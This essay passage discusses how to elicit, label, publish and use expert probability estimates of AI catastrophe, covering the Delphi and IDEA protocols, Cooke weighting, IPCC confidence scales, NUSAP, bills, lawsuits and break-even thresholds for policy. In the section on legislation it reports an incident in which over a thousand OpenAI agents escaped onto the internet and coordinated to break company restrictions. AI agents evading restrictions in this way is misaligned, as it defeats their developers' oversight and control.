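Writers should use a range when the spread is itself worth reporting, and should say where it comes from. "Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, but low and high values for his premises gave anything from 0.1% to 40%" gives readers much more information than "5%, though this is uncertain". In the Cambridge experiments, vague statements like the second one reduced trust more than ranges did.

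If the speaker used only words, the writer should quote them. Hinton refused to give a number when he said that extinction was "not inconceivable", so any percentage attached to his view would be the writer's. An expert who wants to recommend a policy should argue for it openly, because a phrase like "a real chance" makes the recommendation sound like a forecast. An expert who has almost no evidence either way may help a government more by saying "I don't know, and here is what would help me find out" than by saying "25%".

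## Publishing a score so that the judgement stays visible

An organisation that publishes a number can do more to keep the judgement behind it visible than anyone who later quotes the number. The organisation picks the experts, words the questions and decides how much of the working to publish. Most of the useful practices come from fields where experts have long had to make their guesses public, such as nuclear safety, ecology, climate science and intelligence.

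### Before anyone gives a number

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting numbers from experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on automating it with language models, traces it to the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described in 1963. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after several anonymous rounds the highest was only about twice the lowest. People can move towards a group's answer without learning anything about the question, so this agreement doesn't show that the final answers were accurate.

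The IDEA protocol keeps the anonymous rounds but does not aim for agreement. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, mainly to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. Each expert revises their answer privately, and the organisers combine the final answers mathematically. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) presents the protocol to ecologists, who often have to predict quantities such as the number of koalas from incomplete data.

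Experts give four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence (c, in per cent) that the truth lies between the first two. People differ in how sure they want to be before they stop widening a range, so the organisers convert all the ranges to one level of confidence, often 80%:

lower end = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80/c

upper end = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80/c

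Suppose an expert estimates a risk at 5% to 40%, with a best guess of 15%, but is only 60% confident in that range. Scaled linearly to 80% confidence, the range runs from about 2% to 48%. A reader who saw only the 15% could not tell how unsure the expert was.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on questions about managing natural resources. The pooled answers almost always beat those of individuals, and the discussion round improved them further. Unlike extinction forecasts, those questions had answers the researchers could check.

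Researchers have begun to use IDEA for AI risks that are smaller and more concrete than extinction. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) estimates the chance that a criminal group develops and deploys malware, which is one step in a model of computer crime. Cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest hacking-test task that an imagined AI model could solve, and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. They then repeated this for harder tasks. The probabilities are still judgements, but each is tied to a stated test result, so a critic can say which one is wrong. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts are also asked to give a written reason for every first-round estimate.

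This takes a lot of work. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts gave estimates in two rounds. One model, of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, has ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to supply 50 sets of four numbers, or 200 numbers per round. The nine were a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could easily recruit. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop on the subject, few experts know both AI and the fields in which it might do harm. Some workshop participants wanted to test language models as substitutes, but others worried that nobody had validated them for this.

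An easier precaution is to try out the questions first. AI Impacts asked test respondents to think aloud while filling in its survey, which showed the organisers how people understood each question before thousands of researchers answered it.

### Weighting experts by a test

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, proposed in 1991 that organisers test experts before deciding how much weight to give each one. The experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

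With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the highest. Suppose another expert gets four, six, six and four. Eight of the 20 true values fell outside this expert's ranges, when about two should have, so the expert was overconfident. Cooke's method turns the mismatch into a calibration score, here about 0.006, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by chance. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a score for how narrow the ranges are. Organisers usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

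Hemming's *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* cites a check of this method by Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017), who set the weights using some of the test questions and tried them on the rest. In most of 33 past studies, the weighted panel did better than one with equal weights.

Test questions about AI progress would expose overconfident forecasters, but they may not show whose estimate of extinction risk from AI to prefer. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the more accurate forecasters didn't clearly give higher or lower estimates of that risk, so weighting forecasters by accuracy might have changed the combined estimate little. A publisher who uses accuracy weights should also print the equal-weight result.

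### Likelihood and confidence

An estimate of a 5% chance can be based on a thousand past cases or on none. The IPCC therefore tells its authors to rate their confidence separately from the likelihood of an event. Under its 2010 guidance, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. They normally give a likelihood only if confidence is high or very high.

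Applying this rule strictly would leave most probabilities of extinction by AI unpublished, because the evidence is limited and agreement is low. That would prevent false precision, but it would also bring back the problem Sherman Kent described, where people agree on a sentence while having very different odds in mind.

American intelligence agencies' 2015 analytic standards give each likelihood phrase a range, such as 55–80% for "likely", and forbid analysts to state a confidence level in the same sentence. Otherwise, readers might be confused by a sentence such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". But anyone who quotes only the sentence with the likelihood omits the confidence level. IPCC reports often put the confidence level in brackets at the end of the same sentence, where it is harder to omit.

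Scott Janzwood (2020) interviewed lead authors from two IPCC reports and found persistent confusion among them too about how the confidence and likelihood scales differ. For an AI figure, a plain description of the evidence, such as "The median expert said 3%, with no past cases to go on", may work better than a rating because readers can understand it without looking up a scale.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes its largest risks in ordinary words. Neither the executive summary nor the section on loss of control gives a probability of catastrophe or a scale of confidence. The latter says that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", with some experts finding such scenarios implausible and others thinking them likely enough to deserve attention. The report also explains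 that evidence on some present harms is robust, while its assessment of risks from future capabilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

The phrase "sufficiently likely" is honest about the evidence, but readers can't tell whether it means 1% or 30%. The paper could have listed published medians beside the groups that gave them, as it does for forecasts of AI progress. In those forecasts, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that six years of progress would soon happen in two, and superforecasters gave 8%.

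Such forecasts also let readers check the experts later. Bengio and colleagues report that experts gave even odds of AI scoring 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The best score had already reached 88% in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the experts were too cautious.

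The UN panel, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, also describes the risk of catastrophe in words rather than numbers, writing that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its report usefully lists subjects on which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", among them job losses and biological weapons. The panel also states that its members broadly agree but need not endorse every point, though it doesn't say which points had the weakest support.

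### A number with its pedigree

In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed NUSAP, a notation that records a number together with its background. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the range around the number, assessment is a judgement of how reliable it is, and pedigree describes how people produced it.

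A scandal helped the idea spread. In 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a statistician at the Dutch public health and environment institute, publicly accused his employer of relying on poorly tested computer models and publishing their results with too much precision. The institute later brought in Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues at Utrecht University to help write guidance on uncertainty, and they included NUSAP in it. They scored pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. The table uses two of these criteria, with example scores, to apply the notation to the AI experts' median from the 2022 tournament and to METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6.

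| | Extinction forecast | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 3 | 12 |
| Unit | % chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | hours of expert work, at 50% success |
| Spread | 0.25 to 12, the middle half of the experts | 5.3 to 66, a 95% confidence interval |
| Assessment | the experts underestimated AI progress on settled questions | the choice of tasks could double or halve it |
| Pedigree: empirical basis | 1, educated guess | 3, small sample of direct measurements |
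| Pedigree: validation | 0, none | 2, other teams rechecked the same data |

The numerals 3 and 12 look equally reliable, and at first glance so do their spreads. The bottom two rows show the difference. But pedigree scores are also judgement numbers, and adding them up into a "quality score" of 1 or 5 would repeat the problem that NUSAP was meant to solve. Specialists in environmental modelling have used the notation for years, but there is little evidence that ordinary readers understand it. A publisher can instead answer NUSAP's five questions in sentences.

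### What to print beside the score

Readers learn most from the individual answers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the tournament's forecasters disagreed widely even within one group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more, a nearly fiftyfold gap that readers can't see from the 3% alone.

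For Noetel's Delphi study of 24 AI risks, the researchers put the panel's anonymous answers online and printed a 95% confidence interval for each average. The panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 was 21.5%, with an interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval is narrow partly because the panel was large. A publisher should label it as showing how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much these experts disagreed.

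The publisher of an index can let readers change the weights. The OECD's Better Life Index, which compares living conditions across countries, has had sliders for its topics since 2011, so a reader who cares more about health than income can see a different ranking. But few people who see a ranking in the news will ever use the sliders, and most headlines will still be based on the default weights. A range of ranks is more useful for those readers. In the Government AI Readiness Index, Denmark came 5th with one reasonable set of weights and 11th with another, so the publisher could give its rank as "between 5th and 11th", which is short enough for a headline.

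The US National Research Council used such ranges in its 2010 assessment of American doctoral programmes. It recalculated the ranks many times with varying weights and data, and printed a range for each programme instead of a single rank. It also published two sets of ranges, each based on a different way of finding out what academics valued. Many readers found the result confusing, and a programme can easily advertise only the best rank in its range. One range for each programme, with a sentence explaining the method, would have been easier to use.

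Every edition also needs a dated change log that gives the old value, the new value and the reason for each change. It should separate changes in the thing being scored from changes in the method. With such a log, a minister in Phnom Penh or Tashkent could have seen how much of their country's rise in the readiness index came from the new method.

### Candour and length

The Future of Life Institute has a fair reason to keep its reviewers' grades confidential, since reviewers may need the goodwill of the companies they grade. Noetel's study offers a way around this problem. The researchers published most of the experts' names and all of the answers, but not who gave which answer.

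This works well with 272 people but less well with seven. If one of five graders gives a company an A and the rest give Ds, colleagues may guess who gave the A. A small panel could publish only the lowest, middle and highest overall score for each company. Readers would see whether the panel was split, and a company would find it harder to trace a harsh grade in one domain to the person who gave it.

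Notes on method can be too short or too long. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks the brief description of the 2022 survey may have helped misunderstandings spread. She has since answered them in an FAQ of thousands of words, which most people who repeat a survey figure will never open. The *International AI Safety Report* has more than 150 pages before its references.

A publisher can keep the judgement visible by describing the score in three versions: a sentence that is safe to quote alone, a paragraph on who judged what and how, and a full account for critics. Budescu's experiments with the IPCC's probability phrases suggest that the sentence matters most.

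### Whether the labels survive quotation

No study appears to have followed labels such as "expert judgement" or "low confidence" from AI reports into the news. The closest evidence comes from health research, where Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. When a press release overstated a finding about cause and effect, 81% of the related stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The study was observational, so some of the difference may have other causes. Still, it suggests that many journalists state a claim about as strongly as the press release does, and that publishers can do a lot to prevent overstatement by getting their own summary right.

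In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the section on loss of control opens with a box of key information, where a person writing a summary would look first. Bengio and colleagues used that box to say that experts differ widely about likelihood, and the law-firm blog Inside Privacy kept the point in its summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

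Noetel and colleagues explain in a more important footnote caveat that their averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", that 10% is a reference level, not an objective threshold, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. The abstract says experts "judged" 18 of the 24 risks to be above 10%. That wording preserves the main point, but someone who reads only the abstract won't know how easily the 18 could have been 15 or 20. This matters for articles such as IDM's, which compared the results with a 10% threshold.

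The introduction to the same study also leaves out a label. It says that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but doesn't say that this was the AI experts' median. Many readers would take "forecasters" to mean the superforecasters, whose median was much lower. Specialists in eliciting judgements made this omission, so a busy reporter certainly could too.

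Publishers can also give a judgement a stronger label on the day they release it. The UN panel described its report as a preliminary assessment of the best available evidence. On the launch page, the UN quotes its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that the realities the report describes are "independently verified". The panel had assessed other people's research, which is not the same as verifying it. Publishers should check their own officials' quotes as carefully as the report.

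These cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often labels survive. But adding a label to the sentence that contains the number takes a publisher almost no effort, so it makes sense to add one before anyone has run an experiment to find out.

### Audits and corrections

Once a score is published, other people should look for flaws in it. In *What do I make of your latinorum?* (2013), Andrea Saltelli, an Italian specialist in testing models, and colleagues describe one way to do this, which they call sensitivity auditing. The title comes from an Italian novel in which a character complains about a priest using Latin to confuse him. An ordinary sensitivity analysis shows how much a result changes with the inputs. Auditors also ask who wanted the number and why, which assumptions nobody mentioned, whether somebody has made the uncertainty look smaller or larger than it is, and whether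 the calculation answers the right question.

Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres (2010) had already examined the Stern Review, the climate economics study that used the 0.1% chance of extinction. They argued that the sensitivity analysis Stern's team added didn't justify the review's cost estimates, because those estimates depended so heavily on assumptions such as the discount rate.

An auditor of the AI Safety Index would look at the equal weights for the six domains, the rounding down of grades and the indicator about the institute's own statement. It is harder to judge whether the index does the right sum, because people who ask how safe a company is might want a grade for its disclosures and plans, or a forecast of the harm its models will do. The evidence for sensitivity auditing consists mostly of case studies by its promoters. An audit can also turn into a hunt for faults in numbers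 the auditor dislikes, so the same auditor should look at both an alarming figure and a reassuring one.

When an audit finds a mistake, correcting the original page is not enough. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction, and only 5.4% showed any awareness of the retraction. A publisher of an AI score should therefore write to the outlets that used the wrong figure, as the Global Challenges Foundation did with *The Atlantic*. It should also search its own text for remaining traces of the old number, such as the one about the Philippines in Oxford Insights' corrected report.

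### Two figures rewritten

A typical headline about a personal probability reads "10% chance AI kills everyone, Anthropic researcher warns". It rounds off "more than" and leaves out the period and the basis. A fuller version is:

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He did not say how he reached that figure.

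An editor is most likely to cut the last clause, which keeps readers from assuming that the number was calculated. If the clause has to go, "personally" still makes that mistake less likely.

For a company grade, take "Experts give Anthropic a C+ for safety". The range in this version is invented, to show where a real one would go:

> Seven reviewers chosen by the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's safety practices an average of 2.66 out of 4, or C+, based on evidence up to June 2026. Their individual averages ran from 2.1 to 3.2 (invented range).

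A writer should normally drop the second decimal. But 2.7 is the score for a B-, so rounding to it here would contradict the letter grade beside the score. The writer has to either keep both decimals or leave out the letter.

Reporters can use one pattern for both kinds of figure:

> *Person or panel* put *event or quality, with its date or period* at *figure*, based on *method, or "gave no method"*.

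If the sentence is too long, the writer can cut the job title and the decimals first. If the person or the event has to be cut too, it is better to leave out the number as well.

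## Using a judgement number in a policy argument

In 2023 Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her p(doom) as about 15% and called herself an optimist. Her figure falls within "more than 10%", the estimate Hubinger gave that alarmed millions of people in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that Khan's answer bewildered experts. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's figure were about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%.

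Narayanan and Kapoor think that with most of these numbers, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, and policymakers, who are seldom trained to handle very small or very large numbers, turn the figures back into vague feelings. If the figures only tell officials that some experts are worried, they think a plain sentence would be enough. They praise the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and gives no probability, for being blunt, although they strongly disagree with it. But a sentence can hide disagreement, as Kent discovered, and people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both have signed that statement.

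### Eight million expected lives

Some people instead use the probability to calculate an expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 50 people therefore counts as saving five lives.

Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains Tsimerman's reasoning. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million:

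8.2 billion × 0.001 = 8.2 million

The 8.2 billion is the world's population, which statisticians estimate from censuses and surveys to within a few per cent. The 0.1% is a supposition, which Gowers introduces with "if". The table shows how the result changes under other suppositions.

| Assumed effect on the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Down by 0.1 percentage points | 8.2 million |
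| A 5% risk, reduced by 0.1% of itself | 410,000 |
| Down by 0.001 percentage points | 82,000 |
| Equally likely to go up or down by 0.1 points | 0 |

A supporter of the institute could fairly reply that even if the supposed effect is a hundred times too large, the expected benefit is still 82,000 lives, which would justify a few mathematicians' salaries. But the same reasoning would justify nearly any project. Someone who thinks a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction can credit it with saving eight lives, and nobody could show that one in a billion is wrong. The calculation is therefore little help in choosing between projects. It also assumes that the work reduces the risk, which a critic of safety research would dispute.

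A person's p(doom) can't supply the missing 0.1%, because it doesn't show how much any action would change the risk, as a reader points out in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. For asteroids, we can estimate the risk if nobody does anything and how much a deflection plan would reduce it. For AI there is no obvious "nobody does anything" case, since companies try to make their systems controllable anyway so they can sell them.

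Gowers agreed to advise the institute because he is unsure how worried to be about AI risk and wants more people to think about it. He also admits he had avoided the subject, partly because he feared what he would owe his young grandson if he came to believe in, say, a 30% chance of extinction within five years.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a broader objection to expected value. Some people count everyone who might ever be born among the losses from extinction, which makes the loss so large that even a minute probability outweighs every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything we give up. The problem remains if we count only people alive today. A 1% risk of extinction comes to 82 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development,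 while a 0.01% risk comes to 820,000.

### Figures in bills and lawsuits

Senator Bernie Sanders used a probability in a bill he introduced in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of large AI data centres until new laws protect the public. Under the words "Congress finds that", it lists warnings from ten prominent people. One of them, Hinton, "stated that he believes" there is a "10 to 20 percent chance" of AI wiping us out.

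Sanders attributed the 10–20% estimate to Hinton and presented it as a belief, which many headlines don't do. He left out when Hinton said it, what period it covers, and Hinton's caveat that such numbers are guesses. Read literally, the bill would have Congress find only that Hinton said this, which anyone can check, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding that the risk is 10–20%.

Nothing else in the bill depends on the figure. If Sanders deleted it, the moratorium would cover the same buildings, which are defined partly by measurable quantities such as a power capacity above 20 megawatts. The bill also aims to protect jobs, electricity bills and the climate, so someone who put the risk of extinction at zero could still support it. Sanders is using Hinton's number to signal expert concern, a use that Narayanan and Kapoor consider fairly harmless.

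In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They gave no probability of extinction or survey result in the press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, or in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In the press release they argue from an incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also quote promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell short. People can look up what happened and what the companies wrote, even if they disagree about what it means for the future.

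Sanders was less careful when he introduced the bill, saying, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity" (quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). His statement contains no number, but it suggests an agreement among scientists that the surveys don't show. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). That probably means more than 50%, but Scholz gave no percentage.

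In *Congress*, a petition asking members of Congress to support the bill, the campaign group Food & Water Watch refers to "top AI scientists" who see "a greater than 10% chance" of AI wiping out humanity. The wording resembles Hubinger's post but omits his name, his ten-year period and his "I personally think". If he is the source, the petition also attributes one scientist's estimate to several. Other scientists have given figures above 10%, so the sentence may be true, but a reader of the petition can't tell whose estimates these are.

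The bill's own wording contains a judgement about probability. It would outlaw any AI system with a "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six of them. *Reason* objects that this bans systems for what they might do rather than for harm they have done. "Could" covers both a 90% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, so how a court interprets that word might matter far more than any percentage in a speech.

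In November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies to stop them from developing new models. The first paragraph of their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents in July and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups also rely on the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and quotes a line about products "that could kill us all".

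A company's own warning can be useful in court even if nobody can show that it is correct. Suppose a chief executive says there is a 25% chance of disaster. This is weak evidence that the risk is 25%, but good evidence that the executive knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. Lawyers who use the number to show what the company knew are treating it as a judgement. Using it to estimate the damage would be a mistake.

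### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should reject policies that only make sense if the risk is high, especially restrictions on AI development. They argue that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open models, for example, would burden the people and companies who use them. Officials would owe those people an explanation, and citing a forecaster's 10% estimate doesn't give them one if the forecaster can't explain the number.

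Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who proposes a restriction to justify the probability behind it. Forecasters can also underestimate the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this irrelevant as long as people use high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restrictions. They prefer policies that would suit a range of estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

A commenter under the essay agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but says this "cuts both ways". If we don't know the risk, we also don't know that unrestricted AI development is safe. The commenter accepts that a policy should do some good if the risk is negligible, and asks whether it shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. Freely releasing the most capable models might do some good if the risk is negligible but none if it is high.

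In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously, which puts the burden of proof on people who would dismiss the risk. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In both places, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse.

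Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that principle. They treat a restriction on AI somewhat like a conviction, which the state must justify to the people it affects, while Price treats a warning about AI like chest pain. Which comparison is better depends on what the warning is meant to justify. More research or testing is like keeping a patient overnight, but the prison sentences in Sanders and Casar's bill need a standard of proof closer to a court's.

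### What the Challenger engineers knew

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Thiokol, had warned his managers in a memo of a catastrophe with loss of life. The night before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

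The physicist Richard Feynman, who was on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while its managers gave a figure of 1 in 100,000. Price describes the managers' figure as the level of risk they aimed for, but Feynman treated it as their estimate. Confusing a target with an estimate is much the same mistake as the one made over Stern's assumed risk of extinction.

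Later flights showed that 1 in 100 was the closer estimate. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been roughly one in a million if the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, and about 39% if it had been 1 in 100.

Price uses the case to answer people who say we lack objective probabilities for AI. NASA had no large trials to draw on either, and he argues that risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed figures from expert judgement. They can't avoid this by waiting for better figures, because doing nothing is also a choice.

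He is right about that, but his example supports listening to experts' reasons more than relying on their numbers. Boisjoly and his colleagues argued against the launch using data on how the seals behaved in the cold. They did not quote odds of 1 in 100, a figure that described the shuttle in general, so anyone who thought it too high would have had to cancel every flight. NASA had found damaged seals after several of its 24 earlier shuttle missions. People who warn of extinction by AI have evidence too, such as agents that evade their restrictions, but they have to reason much further from it to reach their conclusion.

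Price concedes that the *Challenger* engineers had a closer connection to the danger, since they had designed the part that failed. Two other points favour the sceptics. NASA only had to wait for a warmer day to avoid the danger, whereas halting AI would be very expensive. We also remember Boisjoly because he was right, and people seldom write about engineers whose warnings proved wrong.

Price suggests a rough limit for the risk we should accept from AI. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights, and he thinks a technology that threatens the whole species should be at least that safe. He doesn't give a period for the limit, so it could apply to each new model, each year or the whole century. Almost every published estimate is above the limit. Even Thorstad, who gave Carlsmith's argument a chance of about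 one in five million, would have to conclude that AI is too dangerous by that standard.

Critics call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging, because anyone could demand action by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that the worry is fair in general, but says it hardly applies to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". Narayanan and Kapoor doubt those probabilities, so this won't persuade them.

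### The probability that would change the decision

Both sides can make progress without agreeing on the risk. They can work out how high it would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost, then ask whether the evidence puts it above or below that level. If a policy removes some share of the risk, the break-even probability is

threshold = cost of the policy / (share of the risk it removes × loss if the disaster happens)

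Two policies with invented costs and effects serve as an example. The first makes companies let outsiders test each major new model before release, which costs $50 billion in delays and removes 1% of the risk of extinction by 2100. The second is a long international pause, which costs $50 trillion, a little under half of the world's yearly output, and removes 10% of the risk. Extinction would mean the loss of 8.2 billion lives. At $1 million per life, well below the value American agencies use for their own citizens, the loss comes to $8.2 quadrillion.

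| | Outside testing | Long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 billion | $50 trillion |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 10% |
| Threshold | 0.06% | 6% |
| Threshold if the policy works a tenth as well | 0.6% | 61% |

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of extinction by AI this century was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both medians are above the 0.06% needed to justify testing, so the case for testing doesn't depend on which is right. Neither reaches the 6% needed to justify the pause, though a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and would favour it.

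Narayanan and Kapoor would object that these medians mostly reflect how much each group worries, and that even the superforecasters' median may be far too high. We can use the threshold to ask a sceptic an easier question, which is how sure they are that the worried researchers are wrong. Suppose the sceptic puts the risk at 6% if those researchers are broadly right and zero if they are wrong. To reject outside testing on these figures, the sceptic has to be about 99% sure that the researchers are wrong. Price asks people who dismiss the risk whether they have allowed for being mistaken, and this calculation shows how large an allowance would change the decision.

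Supporters of the pause have a harder case to make, because they need reasons to think the risk is above 6%, not just far from tiny. A survey median of 5% or Hinton's 10–20% won't settle that, since both are close to the threshold and the people who gave them could reasonably have given different numbers. Evidence about the pause itself might help more. If the pause removed 20% of the risk instead of 10%, the threshold would fall to 3%.

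The policies Narayanan and Kapoor favour are worth adopting even if the probability of an AI catastrophe is zero. If outside testing also prevented $60 billion worth of ordinary hacking and fraud, it would more than pay for itself, and could be defended without a p(doom). It makes sense to look for such policies first, but there may not be enough of them to deal with a large risk, if one exists.

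The cost, the share of the risk removed and the value of a life are judgements too, so the result can look more exact than it is. If testing worked only a tenth as well, its threshold would rise to 0.6%. That is between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts' median, so their disagreement would then affect whether testing is worthwhile. Counting a thousand future people for each person alive today would lower every threshold a thousandfold, and make the pause worthwhile at a risk of 0.006%. Two people who disagree about the pause because they count future people differently should argue about what we owe to future generations, because a better estimate of the risk is unlikely to change either one's mind.
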